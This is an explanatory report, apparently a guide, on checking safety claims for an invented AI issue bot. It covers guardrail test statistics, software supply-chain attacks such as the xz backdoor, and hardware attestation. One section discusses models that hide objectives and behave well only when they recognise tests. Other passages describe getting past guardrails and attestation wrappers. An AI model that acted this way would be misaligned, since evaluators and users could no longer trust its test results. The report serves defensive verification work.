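| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
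| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

A single leak in the 300 conversations would raise the bound to about 1.6%. More leak-free trials would lower the bound, but never to zero. The thousand leak-free replies imagined in the discussion of claim 3 would support a bound of 0.3%, which still allows 30 leaks in 10,000 replies.

Nonzero rates also need a range. If a filter catches 54 of 100 harmful items, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 44% to 64%. If it catches 540 of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 51% to 57%.

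The 3/n bound depends on four assumptions, and each can fail without any sign of it in the result.

The trials have to be independent. If the maintainers write ten questions and have a model rephrase each one thirty times, they get 300 conversations. But if the bot responds the same way to every version of a question, they have run only ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26%.

The sample also has to resemble real use. A filter's results on three hundred polite questions about installation are weak evidence of how it will handle an angry message in Indonesian. Drawing the test messages at random from real issues helps, although users may change what they write later. Even a random sample will not resemble messages that an attacker chooses because they get past the filter.

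Each reply needs a reliable grader, whether a person or a program. A script that searches for the exact key will miss an altered copy. If the grader detects only half of the leaks, finding none in 300 replies supports an upper bound of 2% on the leak rate, rather than 1%. The maintainers can estimate the grader's detection rate by planting known leaks among the replies and counting how many it finds.

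Finally, Jin and colleagues' result applies only to the version they tested. They reached Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, an online service that passes requests to models. A project that does the same relies on the service to keep running the same model with the same settings. The leak test covers the bot's own model and system prompt as well as the filter, so it also needs repeating whenever either of those changes.

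### One filter on four test sets

A newer release shows how much a filter's rates depend on the test material. In July 2026 the Chinese technology company Ant Group released an open guardrail for AI agents, described in *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026). The guardrail looks for operational threats such as prompt injection, credential theft and destructive commands. Li and colleagues compared it with ten other guardrails, including Llama Guard 3, on three test sets they made. Two contain AI-generated text, one of user messages and the other of agents' responses. They adapted the third, CrossSource, from five public benchmarks of attacks on agents.

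The reported results include precision and recall but not false positive rates, which readers can calculate from those figures and the number of unsafe and harmless items in each set. For example, the largest SingGuard model, in its slower mode, caught 97.58% of the 2,315 unsafe items in CrossSource, or 2,259. Its precision was 85.76%, so it must have flagged 2,634 items, 375 of them harmless. The set has 1,120 harmless items, so the false positive rate was 33.5%.

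The same calculation for Llama Guard 3, together with the ToxicChat result, gives the following:

| Test set | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 54% | 11% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues, user messages | 53% | 2% | 95% |
| Li and colleagues, agent responses | 77% | 7% | 91% |
| CrossSource | 87% | 51% | 78% |

A project could truthfully advertise Llama Guard 3's recall as 87% or 53%. Some of the difference arises because Llama Guard 3 mainly looks for hateful, violent or sexual content, while the last three sets contain threats it was not primarily built to find. None of the four sets consists of a bot's answers to bug reports, so none of these rows gives a good estimate for claim 4.

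CrossSource also shows how the mix of items in a test set can inflate a filter's score. Two thirds of its items are unsafe, so Llama Guard 3 reaches a precision of 78% even though it flags half of the harmless items. Li and colleagues rank the filters mainly by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). On this set, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 80.5%, higher than six of the ten rival guardrails.

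F1 can also rise while false alarms become more common. When Li and colleagues trained small additional classifiers on top of Llama Guard 3, its F1 on CrossSource rose from 82.3% to 85.3%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 51% to 64%. That may be worthwhile for a bank's payment system, but probably not for a bot that answers questions about software. The choice between such filters depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which F1 does not measure.

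The largest SingGuard model could wrongly flag many of the invented bot's messages, although its F1 of 91.3% on CrossSource makes it look much better than Llama Guard 3. If its rates on that set carried over to 10,000 messages of which 100 were unsafe, it would catch about 98 of the unsafe messages and wrongly flag about 3,300 harmless ones, so only 3% of its flags would be correct. This is probably too pessimistic, since all the items in CrossSource come from attack benchmarks, and its harmless items may look more suspicious than ordinary messages do. On the user messages that Li and colleagues generated, the false positive rate was 4.2%. At that rate, about 19% of the flags would be correct.

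### Reproducing the SingGuard scores

All these scores come from the guardrail's own developers. To check them, a reader would need several things, which the invented project should also publish for its own filter.

| What to publish | Why a reader needs it | What the SingGuard release offers |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | The rates apply only to text like this. | All three sets are public, about 96,800 items in total. |
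| Prompts | A small change in the text around a message can change the verdict. | Sample code shows how to present a message to the filter. The paper prints prompts for generating and labelling data, translated from the Chinese originals. |
| Threshold | It sets the balance between the two kinds of error. | In the fast mode, the filter flags a message if the score for any risk exceeds 0.5. The slower mode writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict without a score. |
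| Grader | The correct labels are only as good as whoever assigned them. | Seven named AI models voted on each item. |
| Repetitions | A model may judge the same message differently on a second try. | Li and colleagues give one score for each model and set. |
| Interval | It shows how far chance could have moved the score. | None. |

The release is better than most, and a reader with suitable hardware could rerun a large part of the evaluation. According to inclusionAI's *SingGuard-NSFA*, the page where Ant Group's researchers list the downloads, the test sets changed about a week after the models did. The change may be trivial, but a published score should name the exact revision used. The models also come in several forms. The page for one of them, inclusionAI's *SingGuard NSFA 4B GGUF*, gives commands for downloading a compressed copy that runs on ordinary computers, and compression can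 alter a model's verdicts. The sample code on that page sets the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's output, to 0.1, so the slower mode can give different answers to the same message.

In that mode, the remedy is to run each item several times and report how often the verdict changed. Repeated runs do not count as new trials for the 3/n bound, because they test the same messages.

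The labels are a bigger concern. Li and colleagues kept an item only if at least four of the seven models agreed on its label, and discarded the rest as ambiguous. Real messages can be ambiguous too, so the filter will probably make more mistakes on them than on the test. Two of the seven models had also labelled or checked the filter's training data, so the filter in effect learned to imitate them. Where those two models share a mistake, the test can count the same mistake by the filter as correct. Having people label a few hundred items would show how much this matters.

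CrossSource has fewer independent items than its size suggests. Li and colleagues used machine translation to expand 562 English examples to 3,435 items, about six versions of each example. The interval for the false positive rate would be about 31–36% if the versions were independent, but roughly 27–40% if the filter treats all versions of an example alike.

Translation also makes the sample less like real use. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests safety in Southeast Asian languages, warns that machine-translated test sets can miss linguistic and cultural nuances and give a misleading impression of safety. *Lost in Localization* (2025) reports that 13 guardrails performed significantly worse on a test set built around local language use, with human-verified translations. The evidence for SingGuard's claimed coverage of 133 languages is therefore weaker than the evidence for its results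 in English. Li and colleagues themselves warn that performance may drop in languages with little training data.

To keep test items out of the training data, the researchers generated training and test items from different templates and removed test items that closely resembled training items. They acknowledge that they built the categories, the training data and two of the three test sets themselves, which may have inflated the scores on those two sets. The false positive rate was 4.2% on their own user messages and 33.5% on CrossSource, which is consistent with inflation, although the harmless items in the two sets also differ.

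Others tend to leave out such qualifications when they repeat the scores. Help Net Security's article *SingGuard-NSFA* reported F1 scores above 94% for all four models on all three test sets. The developers claim this only for the two sets they generated. On the third, CrossSource, the four models scored between 88% and 91%.

Even a reproducible score covers only the risks in the test. Li and colleagues compared their categories with a list of 17 threats to AI agents from OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security, and found that the categories covered eight. Many of the others develop over several messages or between several agents, but SingGuard examines one message at a time. It also leaves out violent and sexual content unless someone trains an additional classifier. If the bot's maintainers replaced Llama Guard 3 with SingGuard, claim 4 would still be true, but the "content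 filter" would cover quite different risks.

### Tuning to the test

Now that Ant Group has published its test sets, any developer can train a new filter on them and get an excellent score. Developers can also tune to a public set without meaning to. Suppose the bot's maintainers try twenty versions of the filter's prompt on the same 100 harmful items, and every version has a true recall of 54%. Their measured scores will still differ by chance. If the results vary independently, the best of the twenty will score about 63% on average, so publishing that score would overstate the filter's recall by about nine points.

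The usual remedy is a held-out set, which nobody uses while adjusting the filter. The maintainers use the public items to choose one version, then test it once on the held-out set. The invented project already planned to withhold a small set of attack messages for this purpose.

Outsiders can't inspect a held-out set while it is secret, so they have to trust that its items are realistic and correctly labelled. Each time the maintainers change the filter in response to a result, the filter becomes a little more tuned to the set, as it would with a public one. A set of fifty items also gives a wide confidence interval around the score. The project can at least publish a hash of the set before the test and release the items once it has replaced them. After the release, readers can confirm that nobody changed the items after seeing the score, and can judge their quality.

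The test is stronger if the verifier controls the held-out examples, as Seth and Sankarapu propose in a protocol for testing claims about advanced AI models. The developer states a property that a test can confirm or refute, such as refusing detailed help with making biological weapons. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum scores in advance, and the developer cannot negotiate them down. The verifier then publishes the result, whatever it is. Small projects could do a smaller version of this by asking another project's maintainers to write fifty test messages and report how the filter did.

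### Hidden objectives

Each test so far has supported a bounded claim, such as "this version of the filter catches at least half of the harmful messages in a set like this one". Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for many such claims, but not for the claim that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues but conceals from its developers and users.

Their argument is that a model which conceals its goal during testing produces the same record as a model that has no such goal. In terms of probability, a clean set of tests changes the odds of a hidden objective by the factor

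P(clean tests | hidden objective) / P(clean tests | no hidden objective).

If the model always recognises a test and behaves well in it, both probabilities are the same, the factor is 1, and no number of tests changes the odds. The 3/n bound also fails, because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several leading developers could distinguish a test from deployment.

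The argument applies fully only to a model that conceals its goal very well. Suppose a model with a hidden objective gives itself away in 1% of test conversations, while a model without one never appears to have one. Then 300 clean conversations multiply the odds of this kind of hidden objective by 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Behavioural tests therefore provide evidence against clumsy concealment but not against a model that never slips, and testers cannot tell from the results which of the two they are dealing with.

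One objection is that a safety case can combine behavioural tests with other kinds of evidence. Safety cases, used in industries such as aviation, are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Seth and Sankarapu accept the objection for bounded claims but doubt that safety cases work for hidden objectives, partly because engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than how advanced AI models fail, and because physics limits what an aircraft can do.

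Whether the objection succeeds depends on what kinds of evidence the safety case combines. Combining ten behavioural tests that the model can recognise adds little, because they share the same weakness. Evidence of a different kind may not share it. The invented project can't show that the bot's model has no hidden objective, but it can show that the bot has no credential for changing the repository except through declared operations. If so, a hidden objective could not get the bot past that limit, however the model behaved during testing. Seth and Sankarapu discuss a similar proposal, in which developers limit the harm that a model could do even if its goals are bad. They accept it as useful but point out that it supports a claim about what the whole system can do, while some laws concern the model itself.

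For an ordinary software project, the claim about the system is usually the one users care about, so the objection is largely right. It is less persuasive for harms that no fixed rule can block. A bot with a hidden objective could give subtly bad advice in its permitted replies, and its permissions and content filter would probably not stop it.

Seth and Sankarapu want verifiers to also examine the model's internal workings. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a false positive rate of 1%. A probe is another model with error rates, so the earlier arithmetic applies. If 10 of 10,000 responses were deceptive, it would catch nearly all of them and wrongly flag about 100 honest ones, so about 9% of its flags would be correct. Because it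 learns from known examples of deception, it might also miss a kind its makers had never seen.

Outside verifiers seldom have the access to a model's internals that such probes require. Seth and Sankarapu accept that their proposal could replace one kind of fragile assurance with another, which they call the strongest objection to it. They recommend that governments narrow the claims they ask developers to support if verifiers can't reproduce the internal evidence in trials. They would also revise their position if testers began routinely catching hidden objectives before release with behavioural tests alone.

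## Linking the repository to the released software

The invented bot's tests apply only to the version that the maintainers tested. To check the bot's fifth claim, that the published safeguards are the ones running, a verifier first has to find out whether the released software came from the public repository, and then whether the server runs that release without changing what it does. The tools for the first check come mostly from ordinary software security.

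### One setting from commit to package

Suppose the bot keeps its limit on pull requests in a file named `safety.yml`. In older versions the limit was five, and a maintainer lowers it to three for version 2.4. The change reaches the public in five steps:

1. The maintainer proposes the change in a pull request, and a second maintainer approves it.
2. Git, the program that keeps the repository's history, records the change as a commit and gives it an identifier, the commit hash.
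3. A build service fetches that commit and turns it into a package that the bot's server can install.
4. The service writes a provenance record, which lists the package, the commit and the build process, and signs it.
5. The service publishes the package and the record in a public registry.

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, always gives 64 characters, and changing the limit from 3 to 30 would produce a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash identifies the exact contents. Git links its commits in a chain of hashes (*On the critical path to implant backdoors*, 2024). If someone rewrote an old version of `safety.yml`, the hash of every later commit would change, and anyone with an earlier copy of the repository could notice.

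A hash doesn't show who made a file, so the build service adds a digital signature to its record. It creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed this exact record, but the record may still be wrong or the package harmful.

A simplified record for version 2.4 might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

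```
package:     issue-bot-2.4
sha256:      9c41…e07b
repository:  example/issue-bot
commit:      7d3f…a25c
workflow:    release.yml
```

A project can use existing tools to link its releases to its repository. in-toto provides a standard format for signed statements about software, also called attestations, which need no special hardware. Sigstore lets a build service sign them without keeping a permanent key. The service presents a short-lived token that identifies the repository and workflow, and receives a certificate for that identity. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets requirements for provenance and for the build services that produce it.

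Sigstore also records signatures in a transparency log, which lets anyone verify that a signing took place, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Such a log is a public list that only grows, and its entries are linked by hashes, so the log's operator can't alter an old entry unnoticed. Maintainers can watch the log for signatures in their project's name that they did not make.

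A verifier who has downloaded version 2.4 can make five checks:

| Check | What the verifier does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Calculates the package's hash and compares it with the record | Changes made after the build |
| Signature | Checks the signature and confirms that it belongs to the project's own release workflow | A record made by someone else |
| Log | Finds the signature in the log and looks for unexpected entries | Releases that the maintainers did not announce |
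| Commit | Opens the commit, reads the limit in `safety.yml` and sees who approved it | A different or unreviewed setting |
| Rebuild | Builds the same commit on another computer and compares the hashes | Something added during the build |

When checking the signature, the verifier has to know which identity to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious package with their own identity and the signature will still be valid.

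The last check requires a reproducible build, which produces an identical package whenever anyone repeats it with the same source and tools. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes how an independent monitor could run this check for a Linux distribution. Whenever a package changes, the monitor rebuilds it for every supported processor type and raises an alarm if a hash differs from the published one. Hashes can also differ for harmless reasons, such as a build tool inserting the current date, so the project has to remove these causes before an alarm reliably indicates a problem.

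### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 the developer Andres Freund investigated why remote logins had become slow on some test versions of Debian, a Linux distribution. He measured 0.8 seconds for a failed login, up from 0.3. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) traced the delay to a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, a compression library used by nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages. Those versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems.

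The attacker split the backdoor between two places. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files that no test in version 5.6.0 used. The line that triggered the attack was only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that the project uploaded for others to build from. The archives that GitHub generates automatically from the repository did not contain that line.

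*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) explains that changes to the library's main code would have been obvious, so the attacker changed the scripts that prepare the build. During preparation, the extra line ran a hidden script, which unpacked the "test" files and linked their contents into the library. This happened only under certain conditions, such as when someone was building a Debian or RPM package (the formats many Linux distributions use). Freund suspected that this condition was meant to hinder investigators.

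Most of the checks in the table would have missed this. The hash of a downloaded archive would have matched the official one. The signature would not have helped either, because the attacker clearly had access to the signing key, as Liguori (2024) warned on the mailing list where Freund had posted his findings. Two people who built the library from the same archive could have got identical copies of the backdoor.

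Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line. But developers of C programs often make release archives by hand, with slightly modified source code, so a difference alone was not suspicious. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* recommends that projects make these archives reproducible, or that distributions build directly from the repository. The bot's project can follow the first recommendation by generating its package entirely from a commit. Any file in the package that doesn't come from the commit then needs an explanation.

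In March 2026, attackers used a simpler version of the method against LiteLLM, open-source software that connects programs to AI models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, while the repository remained clean. FutureSearch (2026) saw no release or tag (a label for a version) on GitHub matching one of them, 1.82.8, so a verifier looking for its source there would have found nothing.

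LiteLLM then audited its earlier releases and published a table that matches each release's hash to a Git commit. Users of its official Docker image had not been affected because the image pins the exact version of each package it needs. LiteLLM now signs these images. It advises users to fetch the public key from a specific commit, because fetching it by release tag is safe only if the repository's rules stop people from moving tags.

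### Valid provenance on malicious packages

The xz and LiteLLM attackers released files that did not match the repository. In May 2026, other attackers got a project's real release process to vouch for malicious packages. They compromised 84 package files of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, and all of them carried valid provenance. SLSA (2026) gives the sequence:

1. The attacker opened a pull request, and a badly configured workflow ran its code with the repository's own privileges.
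2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse.
3. The release workflow loaded the files from the cache. They copied its signing token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

The provenance named the correct repository, workflow and branch, so the hash, signature and commit checks would have passed. Maintainers watching the log might have noticed releases they had not announced. A clean rebuild would have given a different result because it would not have used the poisoned cache.

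SLSA's *Build* track grades build processes by the kind of tampering they guard against:

| Level | Requirement | Protects mainly against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance that shows how the package was built | Mistakes |
| 2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

npm, the registry that published the TanStack packages, provides level 2 provenance, not level 3 as several reports said. The SLSA project argues that a level 3 platform would have stopped the attack, because it must prevent builds from poisoning each other's caches and from reaching the signing key. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but its argument follows from the written requirements. It also concedes that no SLSA level covers the misconfigured workflow that let the attacker in. To reach level 3 on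 GitHub, developers currently have to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, and trust whoever controls it.

Both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, because a test detected a problem after the token was already stolen. An alert for packages published by failed runs could have revealed the attack within minutes. The bot's maintainers could easily add such an alert to their own release process.

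### A gate before release

The bot's release also depends on components its maintainers did not make, such as the model in its content filter. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks models, datasets and packages before an organisation trains with them or deploys them.

Each item should come with two sets of signed claims. Training claims cover how it was produced, including the data, code and settings. Release claims cover what it contains and needs, such as its file format, any custom code, security scan results and required permissions. Both sets include the item's hash, so nobody can attach them to a different file.

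The gate rejects unsafe formats, verifies any Sigstore signatures and in-toto provenance, and scans the files for malicious code. It can also use reports from tools that monitor the item as it runs. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the item and records why. In the worked example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the model tries to contact the internet during a trial run in a sandbox, the gate blocks it.

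All of this is still a proposal. In their position paper, Tan and colleagues report no measurements of how many attacks the gate stops or how often it holds up harmless files. They plan to test it on a substituted package, a collection of malicious files from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They plan to measure coverage as the share of an attack's steps at which at least one of the gate's rules fires. A gate that flagged everything would get a perfect score, so their planned count of false alarms on clean files matters just as much. They also accept that scanning can't reliably find a model trained to misbehave on a rare trigger.

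The bot's maintainers can already adopt the simplest part by recording the filter model's hash in `safety.yml` and having the release script stop if the model file doesn't match it.

### Harmful changes in the repository itself

Provenance can correctly trace a release to a commit that contains a harmful change. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) tested Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors in new commits and releases. Lily spends ten minutes running the new version of a program on automatically generated inputs and records which types of request each run makes to the operating system, such as reading a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of request types that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce on the same input.

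On average, Lily detected 90% of backdoored commits and 83% of backdoored releases. It raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. The detection rate for commits is less certain than the rate for releases because the test included only 13 backdoored commits. Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks, but xz is not one of them.

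Lily would probably also fail to detect a change that raised the bot's limit from 3 pull requests to 30, because the bot would make the same kinds of request to the operating system when opening its thirtieth as when opening its third. To stop such a change, a person would have to read it and object.

**Required review.** Code-hosting sites can block changes to chosen files until a named person approves them. For the bot, those files should include `safety.yml`, the system prompt, the enforcement code and the list of protected files itself. Given the xz attack, they should also include the tests and build scripts. The rule should apply to administrators too, since someone at xAI bypassed the company's review to change Grok's prompt in May 2025. The Source Track in SLSA version 1.2 provides for evidence of whether the repository's protections were active, whether a commit met the review requirements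 and who took part. A verifier can then reject a package whose commit lacks that evidence.

**A changelog of weakened rules.** An ordinary changelog may bury a relaxed limit among fifty bug fixes. The project can keep a separate list of every change that loosens a safeguard, with entries like this invented one:

```
Version 2.7
Changed:   pull requests per run, from 3 to 5
Reason:    some updates need four
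Approved:  two maintainers, commit b81e…4c90
Claims:    claim 2 on the front page now says five
```

Someone who checked version 2.4 can read the list to see which conclusions no longer hold. A script can compare `safety.yml` between releases and block a release that loosens a setting without an entry in the list. The maintainers have to tell the script which direction is looser for each setting, because a higher limit on pull requests and a shorter list of forbidden files are both looser. A person still has to judge changes to the wording of the system prompt.

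The configuration should name exact model versions, because a name ending in "latest" may refer to a different model next month. If the project runs an open model itself, the hash of the model file identifies the exact version. If the model is hosted, the project can only request a specific version and rely on the provider to keep serving it. Either way, each upgrade is recorded in a visible commit, so the maintainers know when to repeat their tests.

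### How often projects revise these files

Two studies from 2026 give very different figures for how often projects revise their agents' configuration files. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, found that 58.45% of 6,145 files had a single commit, meaning nobody had changed them since they were added. In Zarzycki's October census, the share was 20.0% for AGENTS.md files and 32.3% for CLAUDE.md files.

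| | Madatha, June 2026 | Zarzycki, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All levels of popularity, including those with ten stars or fewer | At least 1,000 stars and activity in the previous 90 days |
| Files | Mostly CLAUDE.md and the contents of `.claude` folders; no AGENTS.md | AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md in the main folder |
| Age | Median of 4 months; 66.5% of files under 6 months old | About 42% of repositories with either file added their first one after April 2026 |

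Popular, active projects have more people to notice an outdated instruction. Madatha's sample also includes many secondary files, with about seven configuration files for each repository that has any. A project may never need to change the definition of a minor helper agent, whereas its main instruction file affects all of the agent's work. Madatha's files also seem younger on the whole, so their owners have had less time to edit them.

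Age does not explain the whole gap. Madatha divided each file's commits by its age and found a median of 0.4 commits a month for agent configuration, compared with 0.6 for files that control automated jobs on GitHub. Among files created since the start of 2024, the medians were 0.4 and 0.75. Neither study separates the effects of popularity, file type and age, so it is unclear how much of the gap each one causes.

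The number of commits to a file is weak evidence of its accuracy, because a second commit may only correct a spelling mistake and a file with one commit may still be accurate. A verifier learns more by checking whether the code that a rule describes has changed since the last edit to the rule.

### What can change without a commit

Zarzycki cautions that the census covers files in repositories and not the instructions that agents receive when they run. The second half of the bot's claim 5 has the same difficulty. Version 2.4 may pass every check described so far and still behave differently on the server, for several reasons:

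- An environment variable is a value that the operator sets on the server, outside the package. If the program lets `MAX_PULL_REQUESTS` override `safety.yml`, the operator can set it to 30 and the package's hash stays the same.
- A feature flag switches part of a program on or off, sometimes only for some users. If a flag turned off the filter for one issue in ten, a verifier who posted a single test issue would probably see the filter working.
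- Remote settings come from another server while the program runs. xAI stopped Grok Build's uploads this way without releasing a new version, and a company could start uploads just as easily.
- The provider of a hosted model can replace or adjust it without telling the project.

A verifier can find most of the first three by searching the published code for every place where it reads a value from outside. The project can also limit what those values do. For the pull request limit, the program could use

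limit = min(3, `MAX_PULL_REQUESTS`),

so that the operator can lower the limit on the server but can't raise it. The same approach works for the filter if outside settings can make it stricter but can't switch it off. All this assumes that the server runs the released package, which an outsider can't confirm without further evidence, such as attestation from protected hardware.

It is harder to confirm which version of a hosted model is in use, because the model runs on the provider's computers and the project has no file to hash. Maintainers can log the model version the provider reports with each reply and send the same set of test messages every day. If the results suddenly shift while the reported version stays the same, the provider may have changed something, and the maintainers should rerun their full tests before relying on the old results.

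## Proving which guardrail handled a response

A verifier who has traced version 2.4 of the invented bot back to its commit still does not know whether the project's server runs that version. The maintainers could make the server display its version number, but they control the server and could make it display any number. To check the second half of claim 5, the verifier needs evidence that the maintainers can't fake.

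Some hardware can supply this proof. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that runs code the host cannot change without being detected. Phones use TEEs to protect biometric logins and encryption keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". A TEE can also sign a statement that identifies the code loaded in it. This is called remote attestation because the person checking the statement may be far from the machine.

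### Remote attestation, step by step

If the invented bot ran in a TEE, a verifier could check one of its replies as follows:

1. The maintainers publish the bot's source code and the steps for building it.
2. They load the built program into a TEE. The TEE calculates a hash of the program, called the measurement.
3. The program receives an issue, writes a reply, and calculates a hash of the two texts together.
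4. The TEE puts the measurement and the hash of the texts in a document, and signs it with a key that the operator cannot extract.
5. The verifier checks the signature against certificates from the company that provides the TEE.
6. The verifier builds the program from the public source and compares its hash with the measurement.
7. The verifier hashes the issue and the reply and compares the result with the hash in the document.

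If the program is f, the issue x and the reply r, the signed document contains

m = Hash(f) and d = Hash(x, r).

The operator can't get a valid document for a different reply, because the program itself calculates d. If the operator altered the program to calculate d differently, m would no longer match the public source.

Step 6 depends on the reproducible builds described in the previous section. A verifier who can't rebuild the program can still take the expected measurement from the maintainers' released file. A match then shows that the server runs that file, but not that the file came from the public source.

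### A public wrapper around a private agent

Many developers would like to prove that a guardrail ran while keeping the rest of their agent private. Jin and colleagues designed their proof-of-guardrail system for these developers. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and its settings. The TEE measures the wrapper before the developer loads the agent, so the measurement covers the guardrail but not the agent, which can stay secret. The wrapper then applies the guardrail to the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs.

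The researchers built the system for OpenClaw, the agent discussed earlier for its formal models, with GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. They ran it in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud TEE service. Inside the enclave, the wrapper starts a small server that is OpenClaw's only route to a language model, so the agent can't generate a reply without going through the guardrail. In a demonstration on Telegram, users could ask the agent for an attestation document during a conversation.

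To check the implementation, Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering:

| Tampering | What the verifier would see | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Change a line of the guardrail's code | The measurement does not match. | 10 of 10 |
| Change a random byte of the attestation document | The signature is invalid. | 100 of 100 |
| Change the reply shown to the user | The hash of the text does not match. | 100 of 100 |

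These results show that the researchers implemented the checks correctly. They are weak evidence that the checks would stop a capable attacker, since almost any change to a signed document invalidates the signature. None of the trials involved breaking into the enclave or using the agent to get around the wrapper from inside.

The Telegram demonstration also proved less than the full design would, because its documents cover the reply but not the user's question. If the invented bot worked this way, someone could copy the reply "Yes, you can safely delete that folder" from one issue to another and its document would still be valid.

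In a sample conversation in the paper, the attested text differs from the reply the user sees. The agent assures the user that the document contains the exact reply above it, but after "No.", that reply continues "You should not put the entire $20,000", while the attested text continues "Do not put the whole". This is probably because the model writes the text once when it requests the document and again when it answers. A user who checked only the signature and the measurement would not notice the difference. The project's instructions also include comparing the hash of the text, but this reveals the difference only if the user hashes the message they read rather than the copy that comes with the document.

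### What it costs

Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and Loki, an open-source tool that picks out factual claims in a reply and checks them by searching the web. Running in the enclave slowed the guardrails and the agent.

| Task | In the TEE | Without a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Reply to a ToxicChat message | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
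| Loki check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Reply to a factual question | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

Producing an attestation document took another 98 ms, and verifying one took about 5 ms. The percentages are rough because the times varied widely between requests. The paper's headline average of 34% matches the two ToxicChat rows, while all four average 30%. People who file bug reports would hardly notice an extra second either way.

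The price matters more to a small project. The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. An ordinary machine able to run OpenClaw costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month. Jin and colleagues explain that the enclave needs a larger machine because it has to keep the whole system in memory, including an operating system.

### What the verifier still has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in several other things, including the cloud provider. The verifier relies on Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing key. Jin and colleagues consider this reasonable because the developer already depends on the provider to run the service, so no additional organisation has to audit it.

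A flaw in the wrapper's code could also let the agent run commands inside the enclave and switch off the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text, such as prompts, and no executable code. The verifier, or somebody the verifier trusts, still has to read the wrapper.

The verifier may also have to trust services outside the enclave. In the experiments, the wrapper reached Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, so the attestation covered the code that requested a verdict but not the model that produced it. The wrapper can check that it has connected to the genuine OpenRouter, for example by accepting only a particular certificate, but this does not show which model OpenRouter used. Jin and colleagues leave it to each verifier to decide whether to trust such services.

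Even if all this trust is justified, a reply with a valid proof can still be unsafe, as Jin and colleagues warn, because the proof shows only that the guardrail ran. Loki, for example, caught 81% of the non-factual answers but also flagged 39% of the factual ones. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and write agent prompts that get misleading replies past it, each with a valid proof. The researchers recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the wider community has tested and considers good practice. No list of such guardrails exists yet, so users would have to judge the guardrail's published test results themselves.

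### Attesting a test result

A developer could falsify those test results. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a TEE to show that a particular model achieved a particular score. The model's developer and an auditor each send encrypted files to the TEE, so neither sees the other's. The TEE runs the auditor's tests on the model, signs a document that binds the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes the document in a public log. Users can later talk to the model in another TEE, which loads a model only if its hash matches the audited one.

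The prototype also used AWS Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. They had to quantise the model, storing its numbers at lower precision, to fit it in memory.

| | Quantised model in the enclave | Full-precision model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |
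| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself probably did not reduce accuracy, because the same quantised model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on ordinary machines. The toxicity rates amount to 12 and 13 of the 500 outputs, which is not a meaningful difference. Cost is a bigger obstacle, since the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU at the prices Schnabl and colleagues give. They put the overhead at 21.7 times, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor, not with the enclave.

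Newer GPUs have their own TEE features, which slow models down far less. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar 8B model on one such GPU with and without protection. With 64 requests at a time, protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%. With a single request, the loss was 15%. Models that need several GPUs are harder to protect, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the technology they considered did not support such models.

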